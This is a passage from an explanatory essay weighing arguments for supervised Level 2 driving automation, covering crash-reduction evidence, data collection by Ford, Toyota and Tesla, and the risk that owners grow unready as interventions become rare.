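Supervised automation is available to far more people than driverless taxis are. By the end of 2026, more than 26 million vehicles on European roads will have Level 2 automation or higher, according to S&P Global's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026). A Level 2 car can already give its owner some relief on a long drive, including in places that driverless taxis don't serve.

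This is weaker as a safety argument. PARTS found that cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes. For cars that also had lane centering, the reduction was 4.4%, so there was no sign of an added benefit. Only some of those cars combined lane centering with other functions as a Level 2 system, and nobody knows how often lane centering was on. Emergency braking has much better evidence behind it, and it reaches even more people because more than nine out of ten new US cars already have it.

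Supporters also value the data. Ford says that BlueCruise has driven more than a billion miles and that Ford uses the data to develop later systems (Broadband Breakfast, *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). That much driving could expose rare problems that a small test fleet would take decades to encounter. But Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, so more miles don't guarantee that the company gets the most useful data.

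A car can also collect data while a human drives. A Toyota test car with its sensors on and its automation off recorded a three-car crash on a California highway, and engineers used the recording to develop Guardian. A carmaker could also run new software in the background and compare what it would have done with what the driver did. But the software eventually has to drive for the carmaker to learn how traffic reacts to it and how people behave when they supervise it.

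The most ambitious argument is that supervised systems will improve until they no longer need supervision. Tesla's robotaxis are some evidence for this, since the company developed them alongside the software it sells to private drivers. The difficulty is the period before then, when the software drives well but still sometimes needs a driver to intervene.

Suppose a car needs a rescue once every 10,000 miles and this distance doubles every year. It would take nearly eight years to reach two million miles, roughly the distance between major collisions in Teslas driven by hand. After three years, the car would need a rescue every 80,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would face one every six or seven years, which is too rarely to keep him ready. Yet a million such owners would together face 150,000 a year. Faster progress would shorten the period when drivers are still needed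 but not ready, but older cars may remain at that stage if their sensors or computers can't support the better software.

Someone has to supervise the software during those years, but it doesn't have to be the customer. Waymo used supervised cars too, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened under supervision. But a company can give paid operators breaks, partners and checks on their attention, which an owner driving home from work doesn't have.

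Letting only professional test drivers supervise the automation would slow development, because a company can't hire a million of them. Carmakers would lose subscription income, such as the $495 a year that Ford charges for BlueCruise, and many owners would find driving more tiring. If the software accounts for part of the lower crash rate that Tesla reports for FSD, making owners wait would also lead to some crashes that supervised cars would have avoided.
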